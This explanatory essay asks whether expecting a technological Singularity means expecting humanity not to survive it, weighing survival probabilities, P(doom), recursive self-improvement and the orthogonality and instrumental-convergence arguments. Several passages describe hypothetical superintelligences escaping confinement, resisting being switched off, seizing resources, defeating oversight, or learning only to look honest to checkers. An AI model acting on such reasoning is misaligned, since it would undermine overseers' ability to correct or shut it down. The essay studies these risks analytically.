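# Does expecting a technological Singularity mean expecting not to survive it?

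## What a Singularity is and what counts as surviving it

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve their own intelligence so fast that technology and society change beyond human prediction or control. It would bring superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many scientists doubt that it will ever come. Among those who do expect it, some think humanity would die in it, and others look forward to very long and prosperous lives.

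The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

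It doesn't quite follow, because Good gave a reason to think that machines could take over the design work but left open whether each improvement would yield enough further improvement to keep the process going. Suppose that each unit of improvement makes k further units possible, so that the total improvement is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is one half, the total approaches 2, or twice the initial gain. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks that nobody has yet shown a loop of this second kind. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms, has worked on algorithms used in training its own language model, but he sees nothing close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence in this.

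Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, adopted Good's loop and wrote that he would be surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several ways it could arise besides a computer that "wakes up", including links between people and machines so close that the users themselves become superhuman.

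### Three meanings of the word

People use "Singularity" for at least three different things, and the differences matter for survival.

Some people use "Singularity" to mean accelerating change. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke in the 1950s of ever faster progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history. Vinge, who quotes the remark, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a theory on acceleration. In *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would hold some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In his account, the rate never becomes infinite, but the curve looks vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

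Others mean Good's self-improvement loop, which involves machines that are more capable than people and may have goals of their own. Economic growth could speed up for a century without any such machines.

The remaining meaning of "Singularity" is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In a 1983 essay that Klainerman quotes, Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and in 2025 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both spoke of an "event horizon". Taken strictly, this meaning rules out confident forecasts of either extinction or immortality. Hardly anyone takes it strictly, and Vinge himself went on to describe what might come after the transition.

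The worry about survival needs the loop and the horizon together: machines improve themselves, and people can no longer predict or control the result.

### Early hope and early dread

Both moods are older than the word "Singularity". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that if a machine came to think better than people do, the species would feel "greatly humbled", even if people kept the power to switch it off.

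Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this sentence nearly always leave out the proviso. Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind about the people who would set off an intelligence explosion, though he still expected one. In a short third-person biography he wrote in 1998 to go with an award, Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's famous opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

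Vinge expressed both hope and fear in the same essay. He thought that competition between nations and firms made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, and that nobody could confine a superhuman mind for long, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. He considered physical extinction possible but not the scariest outcome, since people might instead end up living among the machines roughly as animals now live among people. But he also thought a golden age was possible, with lifespans as long as the universe permits, and that people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

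Kurzweil described his Singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian, though its details are mostly utopian. People would merge with their technology and live as long as they wanted. *Progress at light speed*, a Christian Science Monitor report on his book, gives his date as around 2045.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had replied to this optimism before the book came out. He met Kurzweil in 1998 and read part of one of Kurzweil's earlier books before it was published. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the probability of a bad outcome. Some of the dangers that troubled him don't involve hostile machines. People might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Or robot industries might bid up the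 price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live, an idea Joy took from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Joy himself added the danger that robots could replicate, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

Kurzweil and Joy agreed that progress was exponential, and Kurzweil wrote that they were almost the only speakers at a 2003 conference who took this into account. But they disagreed about what it would do to people. So expecting a Singularity does not settle whether people will survive it. A conclusion about survival also needs a premise about the machines' goals or their builders' conduct.

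The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated this dread more systematically in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In one of his examples, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Researchers now call this a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

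Bostrom also wrote that, in his subjective opinion, setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure covers disasters from every cause, including nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids, and has no deadline, so it is not the chance of dying in a Singularity. In his rough ranking of the causes of sudden extinction, a badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans may be living. The figure also includes some futures in which no Singularity happens and everybody goes on living. If the technology proves too difficult and humanity stays permanently at something like its present level, Bostrom counts that as an existential disaster too, though a less likely one.

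### What "not surviving" can mean

So an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes possible outcomes that overlap but are not equivalent.

- **Human extinction**: every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse**: humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though some humans may still be alive.
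- **Permanent human disempowerment**: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. People may still be alive, and even rich.

An estimate of the probability of "existential catastrophe" is an estimate of the chance that at least one of these happens. The chance of extinction can't be higher than that, but it can be much lower. Two people who both say 30 percent may therefore differ widely on how likely it is that anyone will be alive. One may mean 28 percent for extinction and 2 percent for the other outcomes, and the other person may mean the reverse.

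Predictions of extinction and disempowerment also need different evidence. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would escape, adapt or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically prevent every group from doing so. Anyone who predicts disempowerment doesn't have to explain this, because people could lose control gradually, without any disaster, by handing over one decision after another. But they do have to explain why people could never take those decisions back.

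These definitions are hard to apply to the future Kurzweil hoped for, in which people merge with machines and perhaps leave their bodies behind. If everyone did so, *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared, which is literally extinction. But Earth-originating intelligent life would continue, and the people who had merged might say they were better off. Intelligent life from Earth would also continue if machines killed everyone and then built a thriving civilization of their own, but most people would not call that surviving. Whether a person who has merged with a machine has survived is harder to say. Vinge already had doubts, since a mind that lives for thousands of years must keep growing or else repeat itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the later mind could have with the earlier one.

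The survival of the species is also different from the survival of a person. A forty-year-old who expects no great change in medicine expects to be dead in about half a century, however well the species does. Any given person would probably die in a disaster that killed nine people in ten, even though the species would survive.

The two can even conflict. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies saved them first. By that standard, the delay would itself be a kind of existential disaster. Bostrom did not endorse the standard and left the question of value open, but it explains why a person might hope for an early Singularity while thinking it dangerous.

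### Probability and P(doom)

A probability in this subject is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what that person knows, because there are no past Singularities from which to calculate a survival rate. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom says the risk was real given what they knew at the time.

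A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another happens. The most important one here is the conditional survival probability, the probability that humanity survives if a Singularity happens. Suppose someone gives a Singularity this century a 40 percent chance and puts the conditional survival probability at 75 percent. The probability that a Singularity happens this century and kills everyone is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent.

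P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, as in "my P(doom) is 20 percent". The term seems to come from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss reasoning and AI risk. It appeared in newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of AI's dangers.

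P(doom) is a poor measurement. Speakers often leave out which outcome they mean, by what date, and whether they are assuming that powerful AI arrives. Depending on that assumption, the person with the 40 and 75 percent estimates could honestly report a P(doom) of 10 percent or 25 percent. The choice of outcome matters just as much. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Surveys of researchers have the same problem.

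If a person expects a Singularity, must they also think that humanity, or they themselves, would be unlikely to survive it? Whatever the probability of survival is, how should it affect people's decisions about saving, work and having children, and the risks that a society should accept?

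## How expecting a Singularity changes the probability of survival

Anyone who is unsure whether a Singularity will happen has two futures to think about, one with it and one without it, and humanity might die out in either. Let p be the probability that a Singularity happens, s the conditional survival probability, and b the probability that humanity survives if there is no Singularity. The overall probability of survival is then an average of s and b, with p as the weight:

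P(survive) = p·s + (1 − p)·b

This is the law of total probability. It holds for any values of p, s and b, as long as all three are defined using the same period and the same meaning of "survive".

If b is 98 percent over the next hundred years, then nuclear war, engineered viruses and every other danger in a world without a Singularity carry a combined risk of 2 percent. The probability of survival then depends on p and s as follows.

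| Probability of a Singularity (p) | Survival if s = 80% | Survival if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% | 54% |
| 90% | 82% | 19% |

Someone who puts s at 80 percent lowers their estimate of humanity's chance of survival by 12 points when they go from doubting a Singularity to expecting one, and still thinks humanity will very probably survive. Someone who puts s at 10 percent goes from fairly hopeful to nearly hopeless after the same change. Each extra 10 points of p lowers the chance of survival by a tenth of the gap between b and s, which is 1.8 points for the first person and 8.8 for the second. So expecting a Singularity implies poor odds of survival only if s is low, and expecting one is not in itself a reason to think s is low.

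The less likely a person thinks a Singularity is, the lower s has to be for them to think survival less likely than not. With b at 98 percent, s has to be under 50 percent for a person who is certain of a Singularity, under about 45 percent at p = 90 percent, and under 18 percent at p = 60 percent. If p is below 49 percent, survival is more likely than not whatever the value of s. Someone who gives a Singularity one chance in three and thinks it would certainly kill everyone still gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving.

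The value of s can also be higher than b. Suppose a person is much more worried about war and engineered diseases, and puts b at only 70 percent and s at 80 percent. Raising p from 20 to 90 percent then raises the probability of survival from 72 to 79 percent.

For an individual forty-year-old, b over a hundred years is almost zero, so even a one-in-ten chance of the long life that Kurzweil hoped for is better. That person can therefore consistently believe that a Singularity would lower humanity's chance of reaching 2126 but raise their own.

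### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne break the calculation into smaller parts. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They find two ways for each premise to fail, which gives four ways for humanity to survive. Earlier writers such as Joseph Carlsmith had instead listed the steps that lead to disaster.

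The first premise, that powerful AI will arrive, fails if the science turns out to be too hard (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, people can still survive if its goals don't lead it to destroy them (alignment), or if people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do (oversight).

Cappelen and colleagues doubt all four. They take seriously the idea that intelligence may be a bundle of different abilities rather than a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. But they reply that a machine might think the same thoughts as a person a trillion times faster, and that millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and its weapons might be dangerous enough. A shortage of human-written training text might delay progress for decades, but they are considering a period of millennia.

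A ban would have to last just as long, even though every developer would gain by breaking it and everyone else would share the risk. They think an accident is one of the likelier causes of a ban. A bigger accident would persuade more people but is less likely to happen, except for one that kills everyone, which could not lead to a ban. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet neither has led to a general ban.

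On alignment, Cappelen and colleagues mainly worry that machines and people would compete for resources and control, though machines would only have to be indifferent to people for humanity to survive. They doubt oversight because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. If a safeguard has one chance in a thousand of failing fatally each year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 5 percent chance of surviving three thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but they expect the danger to exceed the protection from time to time, and over a long enough period a few such times would be enough for a fatal failure.

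They picture the four as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. Humanity dies only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of each slice failing given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives their results for five imaginary people. The last row, which isn't in their paper, leaves out the two plateaus to show what each person should think on becoming certain that powerful AI is coming.

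| Chance that the layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| **P(doom) if both plateaus fail** | 1% | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |

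The last row needs no new estimates because the figures for alignment and oversight already apply to the case where both plateaus have failed. In the formula, p is the chance that both plateaus fail, s is the chance that alignment or oversight then works, and b is 100 percent because Cappelen and colleagues count only deaths due to AI.

Expecting powerful AI makes all five people more worried, but by very different amounts. The strong optimist's P(doom) rises a hundredfold, but only to 1 percent. The alignment fan already thought either kind of plateau unlikely, so ruling both out makes little difference. The pessimist already thought survival improbable. Only the cultural plateau fan goes from thinking survival probable to thinking it improbable, with the chance falling from 52 percent to 28 percent, because most of this person's hope of survival depended on a ban.

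These people are hypothetical, and Cappelen and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations. They think the challenges to each layer rule out the strong optimist's view and make a P(doom) of at least 5 percent hard to avoid. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a plateau must put s at 75 percent or more to keep P(doom) down to 5 percent. Someone who expects powerful AI with 90 percent confidence would need an s of more than 94 percent.

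Cappelen and colleagues make two arithmetic slips. They write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact the pessimist considers *destruction* 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, and the two survival estimates, 99.99 and 34.4 percent, differ by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues also put P(doom) at between 24 and 81 percent for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working. The lower figure should be 32 percent.

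The table also isn't a forecast for people now alive, because it covers a few thousand years, though Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could apply to shorter periods too. "Doom" here is broader than extinction, since it includes a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. But it is narrower than existential catastrophe, because it excludes a world in which AI systems govern and people otherwise run their own lives, which Sienicki and Sienicki might well call permanent disempowerment.

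"Extremely powerful AI" is a broader idea than a Singularity, because it includes any AI capable of threatening humanity's survival, however it came about. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without any help from the machines. So even someone who doubts that machines will ever improve themselves can't ignore AI when choosing a value for b.

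### Whether p and s are independent

The formula is true however p and s are related. In the table at the start of this section, s stays fixed while p rises, but in practice news that raises p will often change s too.

Speed is the clearest example of something that affects both the probability of a Singularity (p) and the chance of surviving one (s). If machines take over AI research sooner than expected, a Singularity becomes more likely, and researchers have less time to make it safe. Suppose a person gives a fast Singularity and a slow one 20 percent each, with survival chances of 50 percent in the fast one and 90 percent in the slow one. Then p is 40 percent and s is 70 percent. If the chance of survival without a Singularity (b) is 98 percent, the overall chance of survival is 87 percent. Now suppose news raises the probability of a fast Singularity to 60 percent, while that of a slow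 one stays at 20 percent. This raises p to 80 percent but lowers s to 60 percent, because a Singularity would now be more likely to be fast than slow. Overall survival falls to 68 percent. If the person had raised p without changing s, the result would have been 76 percent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that it is fixed, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice".

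That argument about s is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't show how much s would change. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on later models, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to twelve weeks, much less than a year or two.

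Safety work can also raise p. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to demand a ban, and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the city would have been lost, but a ban might have saved everyone else. In this example, safety work removed the pressure for a ban, which is one of the four layers, though Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

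Other links between p and s are more hopeful. If alignment turned out to be easy, companies and governments would have less reason to hold back, so p and s would rise together. A trustworthy superintelligence might also end other dangers, by preventing wars or stopping epidemics early. If those dangers carry a risk of 2 percent per century, removing them hardly matters over a hundred years, but over three thousand years they would bring b down to about 55 percent. If humanity then had an 80 percent chance of getting through a Singularity and was safe from then on, expecting one would mean a higher overall chance of survival, 77 percent at p = 90 percent compared with 60 percent at p = 20 percent.

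This depends on the danger of a Singularity being a transition risk, which people face only once, during the change. Cappelen and colleagues deny this when they argue against oversight. They expect researchers to keep making AI more powerful as long as it stays safe, so that each new system brings the danger back.

### How likely a Singularity looks

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, tried in about 2011 to work out what a sensible person could believe about p. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's story into three events. In A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. In C, the world changes beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A,

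p(C) = p(C|B) · p(B|A) · p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given A. Nielsen thought that nobody understood brains or computers well enough to justify a value below 10 percent or above 90 percent for either of the first two events, and he allowed 20 to 90 percent for the last step. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70 percent. For more moderate people he narrowed the range to roughly 1 to 50 percent.

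Readers soon objected that a product of three uncertain numbers gets smaller if somebody splits one step into two and treats each half with the same caution. An anonymous commenter did this with the last step, and its lowest reasonable value fell from 20 percent to 4 percent. Nielsen answered that an extra step changes nothing as a matter of probability theory. That is true, but the ranges were his own judgments, and they depend on how many steps he chose to judge. The warning against overconfidence still holds, because a person who gives a Singularity one chance in a million is claiming to know why it can't happen.

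If p is in Nielsen's moderate range, humanity will probably survive the next hundred years even if s is as low as 10 percent. With that s, a p of 50 percent and a b of 98 percent, the probability of survival is 54 percent. Expecting humanity not to survive requires a higher p or an s close to zero.

By 2026 most of the argument was about step B. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces, and from 2025 used coding agents, programs that can write and edit whole files on their own. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, is "starting to happen" across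 the industry, though not yet without people. In November he wrote that today's AI can't build its successor alone but may be able to soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, also spoke of "early signs".

These people are worth listening to because they see the work from the inside, but they also sell the systems they describe. People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, distinguish these meanings in a note. Some people count any feedback from AI to AI research, and by that standard self-improvement has certainly begun. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or require the machines to do all the work themselves.

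Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, and that model helps to find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by the same two researchers and seven other economists, examines whether this feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any additional people or computing power.

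They estimate the strength of this loop from three numbers:

- The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into research. In the long run, then, doubling the research effort doubles efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- Each point on the index has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared.

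Together these mean that doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research about 1.5 times as productive. To keep the acceleration going, each doubling would have to make research twice as productive, which would take about 15 percent per point instead of 9. In the sum 1 + k + k² + k³ from the discussion of Good's argument, k is therefore about 0.6, so the loop would multiply an initial gain by roughly two and a half and then run out.

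Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and a different estimate could reverse its result. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and keeping everything else the same would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Correcting for that would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9 percent has been rising lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

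Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Experiments need computing power that better ideas can't replace, and good data may run short. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most become twice as efficient. AI may also do only the easy part of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and they name Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao among those who think it reaches only the low-hanging fruit.

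Machines might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else, because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster but can't so easily check whether a business plan is sound. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it would technically satisfy Nielsen's B without bringing about C. Salib argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves, which would make self-improvement much less likely than people usually assume.

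Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) got a more dramatic result from a second economic model, a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. If machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other kinds of research, the model produces a singularity, in the sense of explosive economic growth, within six years. The two papers, both co-written by Basil Halperin, are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is enough to sustain an acceleration, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would follow if software research were fully automated. Much of the disagreement about p is now about whether machines can take over the last parts of that research, such as choosing which problems are worth working on.

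## The argument that survival is the improbable outcome

If a Singularity happens, whether humans survive depends largely on the machines' goals. Most people who put s close to zero rely on some form of the small-target argument, that survival is improbable because few of the goals a machine could have would leave humans alive. The argument has four premises.

1. A mind of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.
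2. Almost any goal gives a powerful machine reasons to acquire resources and resist interference.
3. Few goals, pursued in that way, leave humans alive.
4. Training does not reliably select one of those few.

If all four are true, and the machine is powerful enough to get its way, humanity will probably not survive.

### Any goal, and what most goals require

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the usual defence of the first two premises. He called the first the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which every point is a possible mind. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible, to use some of his examples.

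Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine could pursue goals as pointless as these. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which he says can serve any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan very well without understanding them.

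Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine a goal that respects humans. It doesn't imply that this would be hard, either. Bostrom thought that a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build than a human-like set of values. That may be true if programmers write the goal by hand. But companies now train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, and it isn't obvious that a goal of calculating pi would be easier to produce this way than a goal of helping people.

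Bostrom called the second premise the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't calculate pi afterwards. It will also calculate fewer digits if someone gives it a different goal, and more digits if it has better technology and more computers. A machine built to count grains of sand would have much the same reasons. Even a machine with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources. After making exactly 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check its count again and again, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom adds that people might be a threat to such a machine, and that they are made of matter it could use.

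Bostrom's most alarming conclusions apply to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand using very few resources. Expansion might not be worthwhile for a machine that lacked the necessary technology or faced equally powerful machines. Bostrom wrote that nobody fully understood how such rivalry would affect his conclusions. He accepted that people might make cooperation the machine's best way to get more digits, but he warned that the machine would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

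### How few goals leave people alive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that humanity would survive if machines were merely indifferent to people. If Bostrom is right about resources, indifference may not be enough, because an indifferent machine may still have reason to take people's land, sunlight and the atoms in their bodies. People would then be safe only if the machine had a goal that required them to be alive.

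Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks very few goals would lead to a good future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future not shaped by goals reliably inherited from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but ruin the whole future because they lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

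But this argument is about worth, and people could be alive in a future that Yudkowsky would call worthless, perhaps as the ones replaying the experience. *Value is Fragile* therefore supports a high risk of existential catastrophe better than it supports a high risk of extinction.

Survival is also easier to achieve than a good future. A machine could get most of morality wrong and still let people live if it cared about them even slightly, because sparing them would take so little of its resources. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so the machine could leave Earth its share and take nearly all the rest. But a machine that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even that much. And a machine that cared slightly about something close to people, such as the sound of human conversation, might find a way to get it that used fewer resources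 than keeping people alive. So the third premise depends on how often a machine would end up with at least a little real concern for people, which we can't work out by counting the ways to miss a perfect future.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the best-known version of the whole argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals alien to ours and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They want governments to enforce a worldwide halt.

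Their case for the fourth premise starts from how training works. In an answer on the book's website, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and would most likely have a mixture of such preferences. All of them produce a red barn during training, but if the AI became much more intelligent, it might find ways to satisfy them that have nothing to do with barns.

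Developers can't directly reward a model for having the right motive. Todd explains in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that they can see when a model appears to act honestly and adjust it to make that behavior more likely. But this rewards a model that has learned what looks honest to the people checking just as much as one that values honesty.

### When most possible states are fatal

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on machines. It observes that very few of the possible arrangements of a watch's parts tell the time. The same is true of bodies and civilizations, which keep working only while something corrects them, as the body corrects its own temperature. The post's author doubts that civilization has anything like this for the dangers that could end it. Suppose everyone knew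 that a monster would wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people paid a high but affordable price to stop it. The author expects that humanity would fail, because leaders who spent money on stopping the monster would lose out to leaders who spent it on growth or weapons.

The author adds a mathematical argument about shocks whose effects multiply. Suppose a civilization's prospects either improve by 50 percent or worsen by 40 percent each century, with equal probability. Across many civilizations, the average rises by 5 percent a century. But one good century and one bad one multiply to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical civilization loses a tenth of its prospects every two centuries and eventually has almost none left. The author admits that this seems to prove too much, because it would also doom every organism and species. Real systems that last must have something that pulls them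 back after shocks.

One reader of the post objected that mosquitoes are complex systems too, so by the same logic they should be easy to wipe out. Unlike a watch, living things can repair and copy themselves, and people can also plan ahead. The same reader cited the worldwide ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as an example of countries solving a long-term problem together. People would also die out if they stopped eating, but nobody worries about this because hunger is an early and unpleasant enough warning. The author agreed that this more hopeful picture could easily be correct, but replied that a few dangers without such a warning would be enough to cause extinction.

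The readers' reply works well for famines, plagues and most wars, which leave survivors who can rebuild. It is weaker for a superintelligence, which might leave nobody to rebuild and would have its own reasons to prevent rebuilding. But the post's author thinks a superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape the general pressure towards extinction, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to destroy itself.

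### From "few" to "improbable"

Even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals would leave people alive, it doesn't follow that survival is improbable. Let h be the probability that training gives a superintelligence a goal that leaves people alive, and m the probability that people survive anyway if training fails to do this. Then

s = h + (1 − h)·m

The first three premises imply that m is close to zero, so s is roughly equal to h, but they don't imply that h is low. A good archer can hit a small target nine times out of ten, and if h is 90 percent, humanity has at least a 90 percent chance of surviving, however small the target is. Getting a low h just by counting goals requires assuming that training picks among them more or less at random.

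That assumption relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. People sometimes apply the principle directly to the Singularity. They argue that nobody can predict what follows it, so there is no reason to favour either outcome and humanity's chance of survival must be 50 percent. But the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities, as the following table shows for a world of eight billion people.

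| Possibilities with equal probability | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 50% |
| Extinction, collapse with survivors, disempowerment without collapse, or none of these | 25% |
| Any number of survivors from zero to eight billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Any combination of people who live and people who die | Effectively zero |

All four rows apply the same rule to the same ignorance. In the last row, each person independently has an even chance of dying, so the chance that everyone dies is one half multiplied by itself eight billion times. An individual's chance of surviving is about 50 percent in the last two rows, and also in the first if "humanity survives" means that everyone does. The risk of extinction therefore falls from one half in the first row to almost zero in the last, even though each person's chance of surviving stays the same.

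This doesn't mean that extinction is very unlikely, since there is no reason to prefer the bottom rows to the top one. The last row is a particularly bad description, because whatever killed one person would probably threaten everyone else too. Choosing between the rows requires knowing something about the causes of death, and then the argument no longer starts from ignorance.

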